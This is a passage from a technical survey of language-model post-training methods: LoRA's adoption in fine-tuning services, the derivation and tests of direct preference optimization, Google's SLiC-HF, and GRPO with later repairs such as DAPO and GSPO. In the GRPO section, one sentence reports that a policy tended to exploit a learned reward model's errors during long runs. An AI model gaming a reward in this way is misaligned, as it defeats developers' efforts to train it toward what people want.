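Thinking Machines had a commercial interest in these findings. Kellogg (2025) pointed out in *ThinkyMachines* that the company announced Tinker, a service that trains models with LoRA, within days of publishing the study. However, the study's methods are easy to check, because Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives instructions for repeating the experiments with free software. A small replication on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, also found that LoRA could match full fine-tuning on limited data and that its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The practitioner kalomaze also discusses the study in *RL Learning with LoRA*, which describes adding LoRA to prime-rl, a program for reinforcement learning.

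*LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, training either reaches a best possible low-rank solution or fails in an easily noticed way. The proof does not establish whether the best low-rank solution is as good as the best unrestricted one, the point on which Biderman's team and the optimists disagreed.

### Fine-tuning services

A company that sells fine-tuning needs to store thousands of customised models and run any of them at short notice. LoRA suits this because the company can keep the large model in memory and swap small updates in and out. Training is also easier to arrange. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it.

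Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its own cloud. It states in *Customize a model with fine-tuning* that it uses LoRA to fine-tune models, and lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and, in a private preview, GPT-5 among those it supports. It also offers direct preference optimization for some of them. The statement about LoRA is general and refers to supervised training, so it may not cover every model and method on the list. Microsoft was using LoRA by May 2024. In *What fine tune method is used under the fine-tune API*, Yan (2024) asked on a Microsoft forum how the company fine-tuned GPT-3.5. A moderator replied that the documentation did not name a method for that model but that the service used LoRA.

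OpenAI has disclosed less about its own fine-tuning service. In April 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API* offered large customers help with "various parameter efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) methods", a category that includes LoRA and adapters. This shows that OpenAI's staff worked with such methods, but not which ones they used.

Google Cloud's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023) describes a service in which, as of July 2023, all customers shared one frozen model. The service sent a customer's adapter weights to the model with each request, and the model returned to its original state afterwards. The text links to Houlsby's 2019 paper but doesn't mention LoRA.

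Google was using the name LoRA by December 2023, when it announced in the Android Developers Blog (2023) that app developers could use the technique to fine-tune Gemini Nano, the version of Gemini that runs on phones. Google later used LoRA in its own features. Chang, Huang and Yan (2025), in *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs*, explain that Google tests functions such as summarising and proofreading on each new version of Nano and trains a separate LoRA adapter for a function if the results show that it needs one.

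For larger Gemini models, the evidence of LoRA is clearer for reinforcement learning than for supervised tuning. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* says that the service uses LoRA adapters and lists Gemini 3.5 Flash as the supported model. For supervised tuning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, customers choose an "adapter size" of 1, 2, 4 or 8, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* says that a larger size means more trainable parameters. These numbers look like LoRA ranks, but Google Cloud does not call them that.

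This evidence doesn't show that a leading developer used LoRA to train a main model. A developer that serves one model to everybody gains nothing from small, interchangeable updates. It might still want LoRA because it saves a third of the arithmetic in training, particularly in reinforcement learning, where LoRA seems to perform almost as well as full fine-tuning. But LoRA does worse with large batches and limits how much the model can learn, which would give the developer reason to avoid it.

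If a developer released a model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning, outsiders could check for LoRA by subtracting one set from the other and seeing whether the difference had a low rank. This check is not possible for gpt-oss because OpenAI released only the final model.

### A technique from OpenAI's partner

Microsoft was neither a university nor a small company when it published LoRA, and it counts as an outsider here only because other companies had more capable models. It had invested in OpenAI in 2019 and licensed GPT-3 in 2020. The experiments on GPT-3 depended on that relationship, since OpenAI has never released the model's parameters. A university team could have invented LoRA and tested it on RoBERTa and GPT-2, which were public, but it could not have shown that the method worked on a model with 175 billion parameters, the result most likely to persuade a large developer.

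The partnership also makes OpenAI's role hard to interpret. Microsoft's researchers may have told OpenAI about the method before publishing it, and Microsoft's use of LoRA on OpenAI's models may reflect Microsoft's engineering choices rather than OpenAI's. Google's case is more informative because Google competed with both companies and had its own way of sharing one model between customers, yet still adopted LoRA under the name that Microsoft's researchers gave it. The idea therefore passed from a company that was not in the lead to one that was, though it had far more money and computing power behind it than most outside research has.

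Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published LoRA, and Google was the first leading developer to document using it, for Gemini Nano in December 2023. The evidence falls in the third grade because it comes from products and fine-tuning services. Google already had adapters, which did much the same job with more latency, but no document suggests that Google or OpenAI used mergeable low-rank updates before the LoRA paper appeared.

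## Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses in which people have chosen the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

In the older procedure, which OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022, people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer trains a reward model on their choices. Reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the language model to earn high scores, with a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model. This step is slow and hard to tune. The language model has to keep writing new responses during training, and the program usually holds four networks in memory: the language model, the reference model, the reward model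 and a value network, which estimates how well a partly written response will score.

### Deriving the loss

DPO has the same goal as the older procedure, to maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty. The KL term is an average over the policy's own responses, so the whole objective fits into one average. With the prompt $x$ and response $y$ left out for brevity, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]$$

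Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, everything then fits inside a single logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}\right]$$

If the denominators for all possible responses added up to 1, this would be the KL divergence between the policy and another probability distribution, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. They don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, $Z(x)$, fixes that. It changes the objective only by $\log Z(x)$, which doesn't depend on the policy. The best policy is therefore

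$$\pi^{*}(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. If $\beta$ is 1, the best policy gives the better response 73 per cent of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the weaker penalty raises this to 88 per cent.

Rafailov and colleagues credit this formula to earlier work. The formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With the vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b, there are about 10⁵³ possible ten-token responses.

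The Stanford team solved the formula for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Every policy thus implies a reward, which is high for responses that are more probable under the policy than under the reference model. The formula still contains $Z(x)$, but this term cancels out in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt.

The comparison uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which developers also use to train ordinary reward models. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ as

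$$p(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent. Only the difference between the rewards matters, and both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the person's actual choice:

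$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimization needs only four probabilities for each pair of responses, two from the model being trained and two from the frozen reference model. The developer can compute the reference model's probabilities in advance, and Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory use.

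### One training pair

The model starts out identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose that, later in training, the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. The model now makes the preferred response 7.4 times as probable as the reference model does, and the rejected one 0.37 times as probable. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin between the implied rewards is

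$$0.1\times 2-0.1\times(-1)=0.3$$

The probability of the person's choice is $\sigma(0.3)=0.574$, and the loss is $-\log 0.574=0.554$.

The next training step makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less so. The strength of this step is proportional to 1 − 0.574, or 0.426. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the model would rank the pair in the wrong order and this factor would be 0.574. At a margin of 3, it would be only 0.047. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

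### The Stanford experiments

In its first test, the team trained GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The team used a sentiment classifier both to label the better response in each pair and as the true reward, so it could measure how much reward each method achieved at a given distance from the reference model. DPO achieved the most at every distance. It even outperformed a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores, so errors in a reward model cannot explain PPO's lower results.

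The second test used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people, and preferred DPO's about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's 57 per cent. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 made the same comparison and chose DPO's 54 per cent of the time when its instructions included conciseness as a criterion, but only 47 per cent when they didn't. DPO's lead on the Reddit posts was therefore small. It was clearer on news articles, which were not used in this training. DPO's summaries of those beat the human-written ones 36 per cent of the time, and PPO's 26 per cent.

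For dialogue, the team trained Pythia-2.8B on 170,000 conversations that Anthropic released. Among the methods that needed little compute, only DPO produced better responses than the preferred ones in the data, again with GPT-4 as the judge. It did about as well as generating 128 responses and using a reward model to pick the best. This test had no useful comparison with PPO, because the team tried a public PPO model but could not get it to do better than the base Pythia model.

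These results made DPO look at least as good as PPO and much simpler, but the experiments tested only small models. They also relied on the leading companies for human judgements, using OpenAI's for summarising and Anthropic's for dialogue.

### Google's method from the same month

Google researchers had published a similar method on 17 May 2023, shortly before the Stanford paper. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, also trained a model on preferred and rejected responses without reinforcement learning. Their loss was

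$$\max\left(0,\ \delta-\log\pi(y_w|x)+\log\pi(y_l|x)\right)-\lambda\log\pi(y_{\text{target}}|x)$$

The first part falls to zero once the preferred response is sufficiently more probable than the rejected one. The team set $\delta$ to 1, so the preferred response must be about 2.7 times as probable. The second part keeps a good example response probable so that the model doesn't drift too far. It serves the same purpose as DPO's reference model but doesn't need a second network.

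The simplest variant of SLiC-HF trained directly on human comparisons, as DPO does. Its summaries kept getting longer throughout training. Even at the best point, they averaged 41 words, up from 24 before training. The team recommended this variant for quick experiments. In the main variant, the model wrote eight summaries of each post, and a second model trained on human judgements ranked them.

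Human raters preferred the main variant's summaries to those of OpenAI's earlier PPO model 66 per cent of the time, although Google's model had 770 million parameters and OpenAI's had 6 billion. Part of that lead came from differences in length, and the two models did about equally well among summaries of similar length. Zhao and colleagues calculated that their method needed a quarter of the memory that PPO needed for model parameters during training.

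SLiC-HF grew out of an earlier Google method, which ranked a model's outputs by their similarity to a reference text. Google therefore had most of the practical idea before Stanford published DPO. The Stanford paper's main theoretical contribution was to derive its loss from the KL-penalised objective, which the SLiC-HF paper does not do. Yunhao Tang, then at Google DeepMind, and colleagues later showed that both methods belong to one general family.

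Lambert calls SLiC-HF the first modern method of this kind and says it failed to catch on for a combination of reasons, but does not list them. One reason may be that Google's best results needed a separate ranking model, while Stanford's method worked without one.

### From open models to Llama 3

DPO did not spread immediately. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that people did not find suitable data and settings, including a surprisingly low learning rate, until about autumn 2023. Zephyr-β, an open-weight model that Hugging Face released that October, started the wave of adoption, followed by Tülu 2 and, in 2024, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B. Many open groups had been struggling to reproduce the older procedure, and most of their models had only been instruction fine-tuned.

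The strongest evidence of adoption comes from Meta. Its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, performed nearly as well as the best models available in July 2024, so Meta counts as a leading developer then. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta collected new human comparisons and trained a reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far. The current best model generated 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model selected the best one. Meta fine-tuned on these responses and other data, then applied DPO with $\beta$ set to 0.1.

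Meta used DPO to avoid reinforcement learning. It kept the reward model that DPO was meant to make unnecessary, but only to choose training examples. Its researchers also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. They did not publish the figures behind this comparison.

Meta also changed the method in two ways. First, it left formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response, out of the loss. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected response, so DPO pushes their probability up and down at once. Meta suspected that this conflict had caused some responses to stop abruptly or repeat text at the end. Second, it added a term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred response probable.

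### Services for customers

OpenAI (2024) announced Preference Fine-Tuning on 17 December 2024. The service uses DPO to customise GPT-4o, and OpenAI recommended it for qualities such as tone and style, where no single answer is correct. Rogo, which makes an AI assistant for financial analysts, tried the service early and raised the assistant's score on Rogo's own test from 75 to over 80 per cent.

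OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform. According to the company's *Direct preference optimization* guide, new users can no longer join, and eligible existing customers can start training jobs only until 6 January 2027.

Offering DPO to customers does not show that OpenAI used it to train GPT-4o. OpenAI had its own reward models and years of experience with PPO, so it needed a simpler method much less than its customers did.

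Google offers a similar service, which it calls "Preference Tuning (DPO)" in a developer forum post, *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*. The code example in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* trains the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash. Customers choose an adapter size of up to 16, according to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, so the service probably combines DPO with LoRA or a similar method. The name suggests that Google preferred Stanford's method to its own SLiC-HF, at least for customers.

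Anthropic does not appear to have published anything about using DPO on its models. Its only documented contribution to the method is the dialogue data that the Stanford team used.

### Over-optimization

DPO's implied reward can be wrong, especially for responses unlike those in the training pairs, even though there is no separate reward model whose mistakes a policy could exploit. Rafailov and colleagues raised this possibility because their dialogue model got slightly worse late in training.

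*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an extreme example with three possible responses. People prefer the first to the second, and the reference model never gives the third. A policy that gives the first response 10 per cent of the time and the third 90 per cent of the time still minimises DPO's loss, because it never gives the second and the loss does not depend on the third. PPO would not produce this policy, because its KL penalty applies to everything the model writes and would be infinite for a response the reference model never gives.

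Real language models give every response at least a tiny probability, so this exact case can't occur. But a milder version can, because DPO's loss covers only the responses in its data. Raising $\beta$ helps by keeping the policy closer to the reference model. Another remedy, identity preference optimization, changes the loss to

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

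With $\beta$ at 0.1, this loss is lowest when the gap between the log-ratios is 5. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training with it always favors separating the two responses further.

### Preferred responses that become less probable

DPO can also make the preferred response less probable. In the worked example, log-ratios of +2 and −1 gave a loss of 0.554. Log-ratios of −2 and −5 have the same gap and so give the same loss, but the preferred response is 7.4 times less probable than under the reference model, and the rejected one is 148 times less probable. The lost probability has to go to other responses, possibly ones that nobody has judged.

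This happens in real training runs. Lambert describes a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widened while the preferred responses became less likely. He says the practical effect is not well understood, though it may be one reason reinforcement learning can do better.

For Llama 3, Meta added a term to the DPO loss that penalises the model when the preferred response becomes less probable, whatever happens to the rejected one. The second part of the loss in Google's SLiC-HF paper, which predates DPO, works in much the same way, so a developer could have found a remedy for this problem there.

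### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Several studies have compared DPO with reinforcement learning on preferences, some using the same data for both. Lambert summarizes the results as DPO and its variants being "a hair behind". The usual explanation is that DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, often written by other models, while reinforcement learning scores the model's own latest responses. Sharma (2026), who helped invent DPO, lists this as a limitation in *The Post-Training Frontier*.

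Meta's experience with Llama 3 seems to contradict these studies, but Meta collected data in six rounds, which may explain the difference. For DPO, it used mainly the newest comparisons of responses from the best recent models. This gave DPO some of the fresh feedback that reinforcement learning gets automatically. PPO is also hard to tune, so a poor result may reflect the team's settings rather than the algorithm.

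The choice of data may matter more than either algorithm. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models from 2025, the developers independently chose the same simple recipe, taking preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. DPO makes such ideas quick to test, and Lambert still recommends that most practitioners start with it.

### DPO in recent training recipes

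Meta soon moved back towards reinforcement learning. Tang, who had joined from Google DeepMind, led work on the reinforcement learning software for Llama 3.3 in December 2024. In the next generation, DPO was only a "lightweight" final stage after reinforcement learning, according to Meta's announcement, quoted in Lockwood's *Llama 4*. Meta had learned that supervised fine-tuning and DPO "can over-constrain the model", presumably leaving it less room to explore new answers.

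*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) lists the stages that developers have disclosed for other models. The table combines this list with the Llama 4 announcement.

| Model | Date | Main stages after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO (six rounds) |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning |
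| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, twice each |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO |
| Olmo 3 | December 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning, three stages of reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | More than ten specialist models, whose skills one model then learns |
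| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | Reinforcement learning of specialists, supervised fine-tuning on their work, more reinforcement learning |

DPO was the main preference method in Llama 3, but none of the 2026 recipes in the table includes it. The change came with reasoning models, which developers train mainly by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Once a company has built the software to do this at large scale, it can also use it for human preferences, so DPO's simplicity matters less. *RLAX* (2025), a paper from Apple, notes that almost all the top models on coding benchmarks had by then become reasoning models of this kind, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. These models could still have had a DPO stage, as Llama 4 did, but their developers have not said so.

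Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published DPO. In July 2024, Meta became the first leading developer to document using it. This is evidence of the first grade because Meta was describing its own main model. The evidence that OpenAI and Google adopted DPO is of the third grade because it comes from services they offer customers. Google had published a close equivalent, SLiC-HF, before DPO, but without DPO's derivation. No document shows that OpenAI or Anthropic had such a method before the Stanford paper.

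## Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each of a model's answers with its other answers to the same question. DeepSeek introduced it in February 2024 as a less compute-intensive form of PPO, the algorithm that Rafailov's team at Stanford had designed DPO to avoid. GRPO became widely known a year later, when DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1.

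### Why a baseline reduces noise

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters in a direction called the policy gradient, which makes well-rewarded responses more probable. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, estimates it as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\right]$$

The term $\nabla\log\pi(y|x)$ is the direction in which changing the parameters makes response $y$ more probable, and the reward $r$ determines how far to move in that direction. The baseline $b$ doesn't affect the average, but it can make individual samples much less noisy.

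Suppose a model has one parameter and two responses, each with a probability of 0.5. If a sigmoid function turns the parameter into probabilities, $\nabla\log\pi$ is 0.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second. Let the rewards be 11 and 10. Without a baseline, the gradient estimate from one sample is either 0.5 × 11 = 5.5 or −0.5 × 10 = −5. The average, 0.25, would correctly raise the first response's probability, but both estimates are at least 20 times too large in magnitude, and the second has the wrong sign. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from each reward makes every estimate exactly 0.25.

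Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average gradient. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses. A good baseline is close to the model's expected reward on the prompt. The actual reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

### PPO's value network

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI developed PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO's baseline comes from its value network. When PPO is used to train a language model, this network predicts the reward still to come after every token. If it predicts 0.25 and the finished answer earns 1, the advantage is 0.75.

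PPO also reuses each batch of samples for several updates. This is risky, because the samples come from an older version of the policy and the updates can go too far. PPO therefore limits them. With $\rho$ for an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $A$ for the advantage, it maximises

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

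If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, this expression stops rising once the action is 20 per cent more probable than before. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, while training with no limit scored −0.39 because it left the policy far worse than random on one task.

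The policies in those robotics tests had two layers of 64 units, so adding a second network took very little extra memory or compute. In language-model training, the value network is usually about as large as the model itself. It is also hard to train, because the network has to predict the reward at every token, but the reward normally arrives only at the end of a response. Long reasoning makes the prediction harder, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote first.

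### Replacing the network with a group average

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the value network with extra samples. Junxiao Song, one of the team, had proposed the algorithm and written its first version. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers. A reward model or a checking program scores them, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

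*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that, with enough answers, the group's mean reward approximates what a perfect value network would predict for the question. Dividing by the standard deviation puts questions with different reward ranges on the same scale.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

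Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so training discourages the correct early steps of a wrong answer along with the mistake. Shao and colleagues also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which worked better in their tests. DeepSeek later avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because the policy tended to exploit the models' errors in long training runs.

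GRPO then uses PPO's clipped objective with a KL term. For token $t$ of answer $i$, this gives

$$\min\left(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\right)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

The program averages this quantity over the tokens of each answer, and then over the answers in the group. The term $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$D=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-1$$

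This is 0 when the two models give the token the same probability, and positive otherwise. It is 0.19 for a token twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model. In language-model training, PPO instead usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that this penalty adds up over a response, so it may discourage long responses.

### Earlier group baselines

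Researchers had compared samples for the same input before GRPO. In 2019 Kool and colleagues proposed leave-one-out REINFORCE, in which each sample's baseline is the average reward of the others. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues at the Canadian company Cohere revived the method for language models in *Back to Basics* (2024), published in the same month as DeepSeek's GRPO paper.

For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, leave-one-out gives advantages of 1 and −0.33, while GRPO gives 0.75 and −0.25 before it divides by the standard deviation. The leave-one-out advantages are 4/3 as large. For a group of size $G$, the ratio is $G/(G-1)$, so with a fixed group size the two baselines differ only in the size of the training step. Lambert calls the two methods closely related and says that, in practice, GRPO differs mainly in its clipping and in where it applies the KL penalty.

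Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere simplified PPO further than DeepSeek did. They treated a whole response as a single action and dropped the clipping, which had affected less than 5 per cent of the loss in their PPO runs. In tests on human preferences, a basic policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 per cent in win rate, and leave-one-out REINFORCE beat both PPO and DPO. They argued that PPO's safeguards were designed for networks that start out nearly random. A pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its gradients are less likely to be destructively large.

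Two teams dropped the value network at about the same time and for similar reasons. DeepSeek's version spread more widely, probably because of the models trained with it.

### Results on mathematics

Shao and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model they had already fine-tuned on worked solutions and trained it with GRPO on about 144,000 English questions. For each question, they sampled 64 answers and scored them with a reward model.

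| Test | Before GRPO (per cent) | After GRPO (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 82.9 | 88.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 46.8 | 51.7 |
| MGSM-zh (word problems in Chinese) | 73.2 | 79.6 |
| CMATH (Chinese school problems) | 84.6 | 88.8 |

GPT-4 scored 52.9 per cent on MATH in the same comparison. The gains on Chinese problems suggest that the model learned more than how to answer the English training questions. But it may have become more consistent rather than more capable. When it answered a question many times, training made its most common answer more likely to be right, but did not raise the chance that at least one answer was right.

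DeepSeek later used GRPO on a far larger scale. For R1-Zero, it started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and skipped supervised fine-tuning. Programs checked the final answers and their format. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. During training, the model began to write much longer responses and to check and revise its own work.

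R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. R1 added supervised fine-tuning and a second stage of reinforcement learning, and scored 79.8 per cent on AIME. R1 beat OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with OpenAI's $60.

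GRPO itself probably accounts for little of R1's quality. DeepSeek compared it with PPO on a 16-billion-parameter model, and the result depended on PPO's $\lambda$ setting, which controls how far the advantage relies on the value network's predictions partway through a response. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual value of 0.95 but came close at 1, where the network serves only as a baseline. Cohere's team had also found that PPO worked best with $\lambda$ at 1. GRPO's main benefit was that it needed neither this tuning nor a second large network.

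The base model also mattered. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that V3's pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such material in the final phase of pretraining.

### Faults and repairs

After R1 made GRPO popular, other researchers found problems in its formula. *Magistral* (2025) describes several changes Mistral made to GRPO when using it for its first reasoning models. NVIDIA used another version for the models in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025).

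#### Longer wrong answers

The original objective divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 therefore carries a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.00058 if it has 1,000. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains that this encourages long wrong answers and short right ones.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), which removes this bias. Mistral and NVIDIA used a similar remedy from DAPO, a 2025 GRPO variant by Yu and colleagues. They sum the loss over all tokens in the group and divide by the group's total length, so every token counts equally.

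This bias is another possible explanation for R1-Zero's growing responses, which DeepSeek presented as the model learning to think for longer. However, the objective in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a unit and doesn't divide by length, so it is unclear whether the bias affected R1-Zero.

#### Very easy and very hard questions

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. If one of 16 answers is right, its advantage is 3.87. If eight are right, each has an advantage of 1.

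*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes dividing by the standard deviation as a bias against evenly split questions, which carry the most information. The division does reduce their relative influence compared with subtracting the mean alone, but an evenly split group still has more influence than a lopsided one. With 16 answers per group, the absolute values of the advantages in a group with one right answer add up to 48 per cent of the total for an evenly split group. Without the division, they would add up to 23 per cent.

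Dr. GRPO drops the division by the group's standard deviation. Mistral instead divides by the standard deviation of a whole mini-batch of answers, while NVIDIA kept the original formula. The companies' choices therefore do not show how much this bias matters.

#### Groups with identical rewards

If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, their advantages are all zero. Only the KL term then affects training, as *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so the computing time spent on the answers is largely wasted. This happens more often as the model improves. A model with a 90 per cent chance of success on each attempt gets all 16 answers in a group right about 19 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it does so about 85 per cent of the time.

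DAPO leaves these groups out of training. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a theoretical justification for doing so and found that it made training more stable. Mistral also filtered its mathematics problems before training, cutting them from 699,000 to 38,000 by discarding those with unsuitable formats and those that were too easy for a model or that it could not solve.

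#### Limits on rare tokens

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 50 to 60 per cent before clipping takes effect, but only from 1 to 1.2 per cent. Useful but unusual reasoning steps may therefore stay rare. DAPO uses a larger $\varepsilon$ for the upper limit, and Mistral set this value between 0.26 and 0.28. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, so a token could become 11 times as probable before the upper limit applied.

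Mistral and NVIDIA also dropped the KL penalty. Mistral found that the policy moved far from the reference model even with the penalty, so keeping that second model in memory was not worthwhile.

| Model | KL coefficient | Rewards scaled by standard deviation of | Upper clipping limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | 0.04 | Each group | No effect |
| DeepSeek-R1, first stage | 0.001 | Each group | 10 |
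| Magistral | None | Each mini-batch | 0.26 to 0.28 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | None | Each group | No effect |

Clipping has no effect in two of these models because their developers made only one update after each round of sampling. The new and old policies are then identical when the program computes the gradient, so the ratio $\rho$ is always 1. Without the KL penalty, NVIDIA's version is REINFORCE with normalised group rewards, which is closer to Cohere's method than to PPO. If a company reports using "GRPO", readers can therefore infer little about its exact algorithm beyond the group baseline.

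### Alibaba's replacement for GRPO

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports a more serious problem in large models. Their GRPO training could collapse, often irreversibly, and returning to an earlier version of the model and changing the settings did not help.

They blamed the token ratios. When a program uses one batch of answers for several updates, the later updates use answers from an outdated policy. The ratio $\rho$ is meant to correct for this, but the correction is reliable only when averaged over many samples, and GRPO has just one sampled token at each position. The errors build up over long answers.

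Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable, because a small update can change which experts process a token. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 10 per cent of the experts chosen for the same answer changed after each update. Alibaba first dealt with this by making the new policy reuse the old policy's choice of experts, which took extra memory and communication between processors.

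The team's new method, GSPO, keeps the group baseline but uses one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i|x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

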